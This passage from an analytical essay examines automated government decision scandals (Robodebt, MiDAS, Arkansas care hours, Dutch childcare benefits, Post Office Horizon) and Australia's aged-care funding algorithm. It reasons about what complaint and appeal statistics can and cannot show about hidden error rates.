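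Averaging would have given the right answer if Ben had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It can also miss real overpayments. Someone who earns A$400 in half the fortnights and nothing in the rest is entitled to A$450 on average, but the software would allow A$500. Peter Whiteford, who studied the practice for the official inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that the many people who do not work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. Averaging is especially likely to produce errors for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

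The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt started. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), which condenses the findings of the Royal Commission into the scheme. That figure includes small differences as well as large ones, so it does not measure how much people were overcharged. Staff had used averaging before Robodebt, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. Robodebt dropped these checks, which had made averaging reasonably safe.

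### Rulings that the department could ignore

People who received a debt notice could telephone the department. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary and agency staff to handle enquiries. Some staff told the Royal Commission they felt unprepared for callers in distress. Frontline workers and their union objected to the scheme but got little response from managers.

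Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, a body outside the department, could look at all the evidence and replace the department's decision with their own. They had the information and authority that Wagner asks for in a human reviewer. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal. The official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted at the inquiry's hearings that she had never read the ruling (The New Daily, 2023).

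The department limited its losses by not appealing. The tribunal did not publish first-instance decisions on social security, and a ruling for one person did not bind the department in anyone else's case. A court judgment would have been public and much harder to confine to one case. For example, if a department raised 10,000 false debts of A$2,000 each, and 100 people took theirs to a tribunal and won, the department would lose A$200,000 and keep A$19.8 million. If it appealed one of those cases and a court ruled against the method used to raise the debts, it could lose all A$20 million.

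The Royal Commission blamed the failure on a culture that did not allow officials to reflect on serious challenges to the scheme, not on a calculation like this. But the incentive exists wherever an agency can lose cases one at a time, and it limits what good reviewers can achieve. In the example, the tribunal corrects every wrong decision it sees and adds no errors of its own, yet 99% of the errors remain.

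The government took a similar approach in court. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and the department recalculated it five days later. The Royal Commission found that the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful, both in her case and in one that Deanna Amato brought in June. Once an agency cancels a claimant's debt, a judge may have little left to decide. Redress for one person can therefore hinder correction of the whole system, and a claimant who wants to help others may have to resist settling.

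When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials at the Department of Social Services withheld 2014 legal advice that averaging did not fit the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report in the scheme's defence. In 2019 the head of Human Services persuaded him to remove a section about legality from a follow-up report. Bovens's model of accountability starts with an actor informing a forum truthfully, which officials failed to do with the Ombudsman.

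The government ended the scheme itself. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's senior lawyers, advised on averaging, and on 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Federal Court's later observation that much hardship could have been avoided if the government had either followed the tribunal's rulings or appealed them.

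### The Royal Commission and its aftermath

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission and reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after becoming subject to the scheme. The government had expected to save A$4.77 billion. It saved about A$406 million and spent about A$971 million running the scheme and winding it back.

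Holmes concluded that the opportunity for individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. That describes what happened, but the tribunal had correctly identified the legal fault, and its ruling would have been enough if anyone had been obliged to act on it. Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this gap. They would require the departments to bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention, and the tribunal to publish first-instance decisions that matter for law or policy. The report also recommends that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules.

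It is doubtful that the departments have learned to heed rulings. In August 2024, in a related dispute over how to apportion income between fortnights, the tribunal questioned how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the department announced in October that it would follow its own interpretation of the law. The tribunal had credibility problems too. The government replaced it that month because earlier governments had, in the words of The Canberra Times, "stacked" it with political associates.

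The government agreed in 2020 to refund or cancel debts based on averaging, and a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz secured about A$112 million more in 2022. Her lawyers later appealed against that settlement and obtained a second, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The new settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The lawyers expect to pay fixed sums between October 2026 and March 2027. For people who choose an individual assessment instead, they expect payments to start in mid-2028, a wait of about eleven years for someone wrongly charged in 2017.

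Even then, people had to register to claim anything. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of March 2026, later extended to May for late applicants. The government already knew who these people were, since it had sent them the notice. They could lose out at what Felstiner and colleagues call the claiming stage, even though the injury and the culprit had both been established.

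Sanctions on individuals have been limited. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. After hundreds of complaints from the public, its inspector found that decision flawed because of a conflict of interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The anti-corruption commission then investigated and found in 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while preparing the proposal for cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal forward and later became prime minister. It referred no one to prosecutors because important admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. The government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity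 de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the absence of charges "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

The ability to replace the government did play a part. Voters removed the government in May 2022, and its successor set up the Royal Commission three months later. Robodebt was only one issue in that election, so the result does not show what voters thought of the scheme. But the new government had no reason to protect the scheme's reputation and could order the release of its documents. The election models do not include this benefit of removing a government, and it came two and a half years after averaging had stopped.

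### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with harsher consequences. According to allegations summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), its system, MiDAS, spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter over every week in it. A person who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February could therefore appear to have had wages while claiming. MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

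For almost two years MiDAS could do all this without any human involvement. The state later reviewed its fraud findings from the period, and Robert Charette reported the results for IEEE Spectrum in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018):

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
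| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

This is a rare comparison between automated decisions and partly human ones in the same agency. It suggests that human involvement prevented many errors, but the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have received the ones with better evidence. Even when staff took part, 44% of the fraud accusations were wrong, and an agency with an error rate that high needs to improve its evidence before it adds staff.

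People could appeal only if they learned of the accusation before the deadline. Litigation brought wider redress. Michigan settled a federal suit in 2017 by agreeing to review cases, and refunded money it had wrongly collected. In a separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, which requires the government to give people notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes their property. The state then settled that case for $20 million. The agency's director had left in early 2017.

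### Care hours in Arkansas

After Arkansas introduced the care algorithm that Calo and Citron describe, nurses still visited disabled people at home and recorded their answers about their condition, but could not change the weekly hours of care that the software set. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her allowance cut from 56 hours to 32, as The Verge reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who represented her and others, says in CXOTalk's *AI Failure* that the algorithm did not account for whether people could bathe or prepare meals without help. As the claimants' lawyer he is not a neutral source, but the courts also ruled in their favour.

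*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 disputes over AI systems, reports that state officials defended the algorithm as "much more objective" than nurses, who might show favouritism, and pointed out that some people had gained hours. The worry about favouritism was reasonable, but applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is right, and nearly half of the recipients had suffered large cuts. The litigation also revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had reduced care for hundreds of people. Nurses could not have discovered this error at a bedside, so finding it took lawyers who could obtain documents and question the people who knew how the system worked.

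Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants while resisting an audit of the algorithm, much as the Australian government recalculated Masterton's debt. It also argued that people had to exhaust its internal appeals before going to court, but the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected that argument. A federal court found that the state had violated due process, and a lawsuit in state court then ended the use of the algorithm, which the agency replaced in 2019. A 2023 settlement provided damages and required detailed explanations of future cuts.

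The claimants won on procedure, which a judge can assess without knowing how many hours of care Dobbs needs. The judge only has to see that the letter gives her no way to dispute the figure. Pi and colleagues recommend this approach to others because it keeps a dispute from turning into a technical argument on the institution's terms. The drawback is that a state can comply by improving its letters and still use a bad formula.

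### Dutch parents and the courts

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had two main faults, one in a harsh repayment rule and one in software. Parents received an advance to pay for childcare and had to contribute a share themselves. Under the rule, if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority could demand the whole advance back. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €9,000 and a family paid only €700 of its €1,000 share. The family would owe €9,000. If the benefit had instead been reduced in proportion to the €9,700 paid in total, the family would owe €270.

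The second fault was in how the authority chose whom to investigate. From 2013 it used an algorithm that scored applications for risk and treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International explains in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that an official then examined the high-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why the algorithm had picked them. An honest parent could come under suspicion because of her nationality and then lose her whole childcare allowance over one missing receipt. Removing nationality from the algorithm would have changed which families faced the strict rule, but not how harsh the rule was.

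These parents had access to human judges who heard both sides, but for years the judges sided with the tax authority. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that the law did not allow a smaller repayment. It reversed that position in October 2019, although the law had not changed, and later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

The Dutch case closely resembles Australia's. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of some 230 families. In March of that year, the month of the Australian tribunal's ruling, a lawyer inside the authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her managers did not follow the advice. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021.

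Among the five cases, this is the clearest example of people in power losing office over a scandal, but the loss was brief. Two months later the party of the prime minister, Mark Rutte, again won the most seats, and in January 2022 he formed another government. Voters were also considering other issues, including the pandemic. Still, the resignation did ministers little harm and did not by itself compensate any parent. The government offered recognised victims a flat €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses. Assessing those losses has been slow, and Pi and colleagues describe compensation and reform as still under way in 2026.

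### The Post Office and its computer

People were involved at every stage of the British Post Office scandal. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches and had to cover any shortfall for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, sub-postmasters could ring a helpline, speak to auditors and answer investigators' questions. Many then faced a judge and jury. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

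People chose to prosecute and to convict in the Horizon cases, so the decisions were not automated in the strict sense. But those people relied on the software's figures and defended them against the accused. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about unexplained losses. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000 and won in 2007, and its legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

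English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters could not easily produce any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Many also recalled being told that nobody else had the same trouble. Each complaint then looked like the excuse of one careless or dishonest person, although the same faulty system, Horizon, had caused them all. The Post Office had the complaints that would have revealed the pattern. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon's reliability or disclosed what it knew.

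In 2019, 555 sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates won the first major victory in a group lawsuit. The High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Post Office paid £57.75 million to settle, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. In January 2024 a television drama about the affair caused national outrage, and within five months Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,000 claimants. Paula Vennells, chief executive from 2012, left in 2019 before the judgment on Horizon's reliability, and gave up an honour in 2024.

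Ministers acknowledged that the mass acquittal probably cleared some people who really had stolen. Parliament accepted a higher *f* (the chance of overturning a right decision, as used earlier for appeals) to avoid years of individual hearings for people whose convictions were mostly unsafe. That choice makes sense when the share of wrong decisions is very high, and even more so when the victims are old.

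### The five cases compared

| Case | Whom a person could reach | What that person could change | What brought wider redress | How long it took | Who lost office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Call-centre staff, then a tribunal | A tribunal member could set aside one debt | Government legal advice and a class action | Five years from the start to refunds, eleven to the second settlement | No minister over the scheme itself; the government lost a later election |
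| Michigan | Agency staff, or an appeal judge if the person replied in time | A judge could overturn one finding | Lawsuits and a state review | About four years to refunds, nine to a damages settlement | The agency's director left |
| Arkansas | The visiting nurse, then an appeal officer | The nurse could not change the hours | Lawsuits | Three years to a new system, seven to a settlement | No known resignation |
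| Dutch benefits | Tax officials, then judges | Judges thought the law left them no choice | Press and parliamentary pressure, and a change in case law | About eight years from the start of risk scoring to general compensation, which is unfinished | The cabinet, whose leader returned |
| Horizon | A helpline, investigators and criminal courts | A court could acquit, but presumed the computer reliable | A group lawsuit, then an Act of Parliament | Twenty years to the first major judgment, and five more to the mass acquittal | No minister |

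Defenders of automation can fairly object that most of this harm came from bad government. People chose to average incomes, hide legal advice, write the Dutch repayment rule and prosecute sub-postmasters, and a better-run agency could have used the same computers without harming anyone. A cruel agency could also do much of the damage with paper records.

The objection is right about blame but underestimates what software contributed. Averaging had been tolerable while staff applied it to a few people who confirmed that their income was steady. Robodebt could apply it to hundreds of thousands because it no longer needed anyone's agreement. In all five cases, the institution also made affected people disprove its claim with payslips, receipts or technical records they might not have. Officials who demand such proof have to deal with the people who cannot provide it and may start to doubt the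 demand, whereas software can keep sending letters. Horizon shows, however, that officials may also go for years without doubting.

### Who contests, and what they obtain

Pi and colleagues collected 43 disputes from research papers, news reports and a database of AI incidents, and recorded who objected, how the institution responded and what changed. The cases include disputes over benefits, exam grades, facial recognition and chatbots, as well as protests over military contracts.

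Affected people took part in 26 of the 43 disputes, but the review lists only two in which they acted without a campaign group, union, professional body or regulator. In one, a customer sued McDonald's over voice recordings at a drive-through and got no clear result. In the other, Jake Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him. As in Moffatt's case, people in the review generally do best when the harm is concrete and they can trace it to one institution.

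The review records compensation or restored entitlements in six of the 26 disputes, compared with nine in which the institution abandoned the system. Campaigns may therefore find it easier to stop a system than to repair the harm it did. But these counts are rough. Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm that had put frontline doctors at the back of the queue for a COVID-19 vaccine. The doctors presumably got their vaccine sooner, but the review does not count this as a restored entitlement. One of the six successes is also doubtful, because the review's table lists compensation in a dispute over wages at McDonald's that its summary describes as continuing.

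How quickly people got redress depended heavily on whether the institution had another method ready to use. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades in England, and within days the government went back to teachers' assessments, which schools had already submitted. In Idaho, disabled people sued in 2012 over a care budget formula that the state called a trade secret. They won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace the formula, but in March 2025 a court held the state in contempt for not having finished the replacement, and the work was still incomplete in 2026.

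None of these numbers is a success rate, because Pi and colleagues searched for cases using words such as "lawsuit" and "protest" and stopped once further cases added no new patterns. The sample leaves out people who complained privately and gave up, and agencies that corrected a mistake after one phone call. The review is more informative about tactics. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, blamed their own staff or gave small concessions, often moving from one response to the next as each failed.

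### Trust after a scandal, and the missing comparison

If answerability supports social cohesion, these scandals should have damaged victims' trust, but none of the five inquiries or sets of court cases measured this effect. The Royal Commission lists loss of faith in government among Robodebt's effects, alongside debt, anxiety and stigma. This is plausible, but it rests on witness testimony. People who come forward to give evidence may be angrier than other victims, and nobody had asked them about their trust beforehand.

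National polls cannot isolate the effect of false debts on trust in government. The Dutch cabinet fell during a pandemic, when people had many other reasons to change their opinion of the government. A better study would compare people who received a false debt with similar people who did not, using surveys or voting records from before and after. It could also compare victims who received compensation early with those still waiting, to find out whether redress repairs trust or comes too late to do so. Australia's staggered payments between 2026 and 2028 would allow a version of this second comparison. However, people choose between the quick payment and the slow one, so the two groups will differ from the start.

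A larger difficulty is that governments hold inquiries only when something has gone badly wrong, so these five scandals cannot show how often automated decisions go wrong or whether officials would have done better. The Michigan figures and the Australian department's test of averaging come closest to comparing automated decisions with officials' decisions. But the Michigan figures do not compare like with like, and the Australian department assumed that its staff's calculations were correct.

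Officials working without such software have produced similar disasters. In the Windrush scandal, which became public in 2018, the British Home Office treated people who had lawfully lived in the country for decades as illegal immigrants. Some lost jobs, homes or medical care, and the government deported others. Wendy Williams, in her *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (2020), described officials who demanded documents for each year of residence, which many people could not have kept. Victims could speak to a human decision-maker and the home secretary resigned, but compensation was slow. Government agencies evidently demand that people prove their innocence with records they do not have even without computers, though computers can let them do this to far more people in a week.

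## What complaint and appeal records show

Complaint and appeal offices keep records of ordinary disputes, which show how many people object and how many decisions change. The number of wrong decisions remains unknown because nobody reviews the cases of people who accept a decision or give up. Australia has produced a much-debated set of these records since November 2025, when the government stopped assessors from overruling the software that decides how much home care an older person receives.

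### A questionnaire that sets the level of care

An assessor visits or telephones the older person and enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns a funding level under the Support at Home programme, as Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Assessors may write notes about the person, but The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the algorithm does not use these notes. About 24% of assessments are done by phone, so the assessor cannot watch the person climb a step or make a cup of tea.

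According to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, the algorithm uses three kinds of information: what the person can do, how well their present help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that complicate their care. Published rules set out the first two but leave out the statistical equations used for the third.

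The order of these steps can affect the result. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged-care system, argues in the submission *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that physical ability is given too much weight at the start. A man with dementia may be able to shower himself but not remember to turn off the hot water. The algorithm may classify him as independent and steer him towards a low level of funding before it accounts for his memory.

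A second algorithm decides how soon care begins, by adding up points:

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Urgent need for home support | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Has waited over six months and lives in a small rural town or remote area | 1 |

A person needs five points to count as urgent, which should mean care within a month. Someone with no more than one point has standard priority and an estimated wait of seven to eight months. For example, a woman with dementia who lives alone in her own flat in Sydney, is not Indigenous and urgently needs help would have four points. Nothing else in the table could apply to her, so she could not be classed as urgent however serious her condition became. On 31 December 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people waiting were classed as urgent.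 In June 2026 the government gave everyone with motor neurone disease five points automatically, but it gave assessors no more discretion.

Assessors could override the algorithm during a small trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people. The government promised them the same power in early guidance but removed it before the new programme started. They may still override the result to recommend short-term care or a nursing home, but if they recommend continuing help at home, they have to accept the algorithm's level. When senators asked what was left for the responsible official to decide, a department representative replied, "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm". This is close to what Wagner calls quasi-automation, except that the law, rather than haste or habit, stops the assessor from changing the result.

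### The case for consistency

The government had a serious reason for limiting discretion. Officials told the Senate that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different amounts of care depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20% to 25% of home-care packages at the highest level overall, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. People had also accumulated A$4 billion in unspent care funding, which the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, said could now go to those in genuine need (HelloCare, 2026).

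Money for care is limited, so an assessor who is generous to one person may make someone else wait longer. Applying a rule without exceptions protects people who have no one to argue for them.

The government's figures are weaker evidence than they look. A region with a 60% approval rate might have lenient assessors or an older and sicker population. To tell which, the department would need several assessors to rate the same people. People may have left money unspent because they received too much, were saving for an emergency or could not find a carer to hire.

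Rae also said that the wait for an assessment had fallen from as much as ten months to consistently less than one month. The Inspector-General of Aged Care reports a median wait of 25 days in early 2026, down from 27 days in 2024–25 but up from 14 in 2020–21. The worst delays may have become rarer, but the typical wait has hardly improved since 2024–25. The median time from first application to the start of continuing services was 347 days.

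Applying a rule consistently also helps only if the rule is sound. The department told assessors that it had built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments, collected in a three-month trial in 2023. It had hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether those data were good enough, and Taylor Fry's report is included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing papers. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would work alongside funding decisions without determining them. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding.

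The trial also collected little data on some conditions that matter for home care. Assessors completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression for fewer than 3% of participants, probably because most people did not meet the criteria for using them. They seldom used the memory and reasoning tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. These gaps make the Inspector-General's concern about dementia harder to dismiss, though they do not prove that the algorithm underestimates it.

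Aged Care Insite adds that the tool combines 11 separate tests, each with its own error rate, so the errors accumulate. If each test were independently wrong 5% of the time, a person who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one error. Few people take all 11, however, and with three tests the chance falls to 14%. A small error also may not change a person's funding level. A more serious criticism is that nobody has studied how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to need.

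### The Ombudsman's report and its limits

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation found that the public could not tell how an assessor's answers led to a result. It also found that the department had not followed the Robodebt inquiry's recommendation on review and openness, or its recommendation for a body to audit automated decisions.

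The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. A year earlier, an official had written in one of the emails released in July that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because anyone who has the rules and equations that make up an algorithm can examine it, but the people this one assessed did not have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, though the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use this information to reproduce a result.

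The investigation supports a finding about answerability, because an assessor who thinks a result is wrong cannot change it and the older person cannot find out how it was reached. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often people received the wrong level of care, so it does not prove that the algorithm is less accurate than the assessors it overrules.

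The department defended the algorithm by citing a 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed later changes. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman recommended that the law let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation. The Senate had already passed a bill in July to return decisions about support levels to human assessors, but the law still gave them no such power when the Ombudsman reported. A Senate committee repeated the demand in an interim report in November, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027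 and has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year.

Assessors have some influence over the result because they choose the answers. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a June change that made assessment errors easier to correct but left the algorithm's result binding. An assessor who believes a client needs more help could be tempted to describe her as slightly frailer than she is. This would be worse than an open override because nobody would record it. The software already prompts assessors for a reason in the few situations where they can still override the result. If they could also do so for continuing home care, the department could compare override rates between regions and see which conditions the algorithm handles badly. It could then limit favouritism without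 forbidding every exception.

### Counting the requests for review

People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days to ask the department in writing to review it. Liao reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. (SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) gives 178 for the earlier year and dates the 989 to March 2026.) By early June the department had finalised 606 of them:

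| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Only the first two rows clearly count decisions on the merits. In 132 of those 224 cases, or 59%, the department changed the decision. If it also decided the 65 unexplained cases on the merits, the true figure would be between 46% (if it affirmed them all) and 68% (if it changed them all). But someone defending the tool could divide the 132 by all 606 finalised requests and report that only 22% led to a change.

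The share of finalised requests that led to a different decision also rose over time. When officials gave evidence to the Senate, they had registered about 800 requests and finalised 181, of which 24 (13%) had led to a different decision. Of the 425 finalised between then and early June, 108 (25%) did. Reviewers may have closed withdrawn and invalid requests first and left the disputes that needed work until later. If so, the early figure made the tool look better than it was.

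The rate of review requests rose roughly fourteenfold, although the number of requests rose less than sixfold. According to GEN Aged Care Data's *Assessments for aged care*, assessors completed 524,000 assessments in 2024–25, so about 3 people in every 10,000 asked for a review. In March 2026 Rae reported 800 requests from more than 180,000 assessments since November, or about 44 in every 10,000.

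Removing the override cannot explain all of this, because the government introduced a new law, new funding levels and new user charges at the same time. More than half of the assessments in 2024–25 were for basic home support, where people may have had less to gain from a dispute. News reports and politicians' criticism may also have prompted people to ask for a review. A fairer comparison would be between similar people assessed for the same kind of service just before and just after 1 November, but even these two groups would face different charges.

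People seldom complain about mistakes in their favour, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the government is right that assessors used to give many people too much, those people had no reason to complain. An algorithm that corrected this would produce a surge of complaints even if every new decision were accurate, and an algorithm that gave people too little would produce the same surge.

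The 59% of decisions changed on review is also weaker evidence about the algorithm than it appears. According to the department's guidance, the rules allow only the continuing level of home care that the algorithm produces. If reviewers have to follow the same rules, they can correct a wrong answer about whether someone can walk unaided, but must uphold a result that is wrong because the algorithm gives dementia too little weight. The 132 changes may therefore mostly have corrected errors in what assessors entered, and the 92 affirmed decisions may include people whose care does not meet their needs. The figures may also include disputes unrelated to the algorithm, since officials described the requests as concerning decisions by assessment organisations in general.

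More than half of the finalised requests ended in withdrawal or a finding of no legal standing. A person might withdraw because a new assessment had solved the problem, the process was exhausting, or she had moved into a nursing home. The published figures combine these cases, although they are very different outcomes for redress. Some people also die while waiting. HelloCare describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had rated acceptable.

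The changed decisions could still help other people. In a 2024 report on tribunal rulings, the Commonwealth Ombudsman urged every agency to learn from reviews of its decisions as well as carrying them out. If 40 of the 132 changes involved the same misunderstood question, for example, the department could rewrite the question and reopen the cases of people who had answered it but never complained.

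### How many errors nobody reports

Rae pointed out that the 800 requests for review came from fewer than 0.5 per cent of people. An opposition politician cited the same requests as evidence of a systemic failure. The number of requests supports neither position, because estimating errors from it requires knowing what share of wronged people asked for a review.

Suppose, for simplicity, that 44 people in every 10,000 ask for a review and the department decides all their cases. If it finds 59% of those decisions wrong, and is right about them, that makes 26 errors. The total number of errors could be almost anything:

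| Share of wronged people who ask for a review | Wrong decisions per 10,000 | Errors that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 52 | 26 |
| 1 in 10 | 260 | 234 |
| 1 in 50 | 1,300 | 1,274 |

In the top row, the algorithm gives almost everyone the right result, and people are good at recognising when it is wrong. In the bottom row, 13% of decisions are wrong and nearly all the errors go uncorrected. An appeal office would publish the same figures in both cases. The Inspector-General of Aged Care notes that older people who are frail, traumatised or without support find formal complaints hard to make. This is a reason to suspect that many older people stay silent and to look for unreported errors, but it does not show how many there are.

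An audit could distinguish the two situations by having clinicians assess 400 randomly chosen people without seeing the algorithm's results. They should find about 2 wrong decisions if the top row is true and about 52 if the bottom row is true. Two clinicians would need to assess each person separately, because experts also disagree with each other. If they disagreed about 40 of the 400 people, the audit couldn't measure an error rate as low as 2 in 400, but it might still detect one of 52 in 400.

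The department could also test whether people with good cases stay silent. It could telephone 5,000 people chosen at random and offer to help them request a review. At the usual rate, 22 of them would have requested one anyway. Suppose the calls lead to another 78 requests. If reviewers changed about 46 of those 78 decisions, the usual 59%, then many people with good cases had been staying silent. If reviewers changed only 2 or 3, people with good reason to complain would seem to be doing so already. The result would not cover anyone who declined the offer, so an audit would still be useful.

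What happens to people after their assessment is a third kind of evidence. If people at a given funding level often enter hospital or a nursing home soon afterwards, the level may be too low for them. Any comparison would have to account for how ill they were to begin with.

### Health insurers and social media platforms

In the United States, private insurers that cover older people under the federal Medicare programme often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, or 6.4%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the appealed denials.

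Of every 1,000 denials, 117 led to an appeal and 96 of those appeals succeeded. Nobody appealed the other 883. The share of all denials that were wrong was about 10% if the unappealed ones were all correct, and 82% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true share is probably in between, since people with hopeless cases have little reason to appeal. An overturned denial is not always the insurer's mistake, because the doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it later. The patient still waited for treatment, but a better form might solve that problem.

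Reversal rates also vary widely within one industry. In plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov, KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023 and that insurers overturned 44% of the denials that were appealed. The denied claims were mostly for care that patients had already received. Doctors have more reason to help with an appeal when they need permission to operate than when they have already operated.

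None of these figures shows how many denials involved AI. In a pending lawsuit, families of patients allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to end payment for nursing care too early, and that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. The company denies that the program makes coverage decisions. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The timing suggests that automation contributed, but the company might have become stricter without it. Regulators could settle much of the question by requiring insurers to record, for each denial, whether software recommended it and whether a clinician changed the recommendation.

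Social media platforms receive far more appeals because appealing takes only a few clicks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from the smallest, to consider complaints about content they remove or accounts they suspend. The European Commission announced in February 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million such decisions since 2024 and platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, around 30%.

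Making appeals easier lowers the reversal rate, because when appealing is hard, only people with strong cases persist. A 30% reversal rate is therefore not necessarily less alarming than the Medicare insurers' 82%. If 80 of 100 appeals succeed when appealing is hard, and 300 of 1,000 succeed once it becomes easy, the reversal rate falls from 80% to 30%, but the process corrects nearly four times as many decisions. An institution should not get credit for a falling reversal rate until somebody has checked whether its decisions improved or its appeals became easier.

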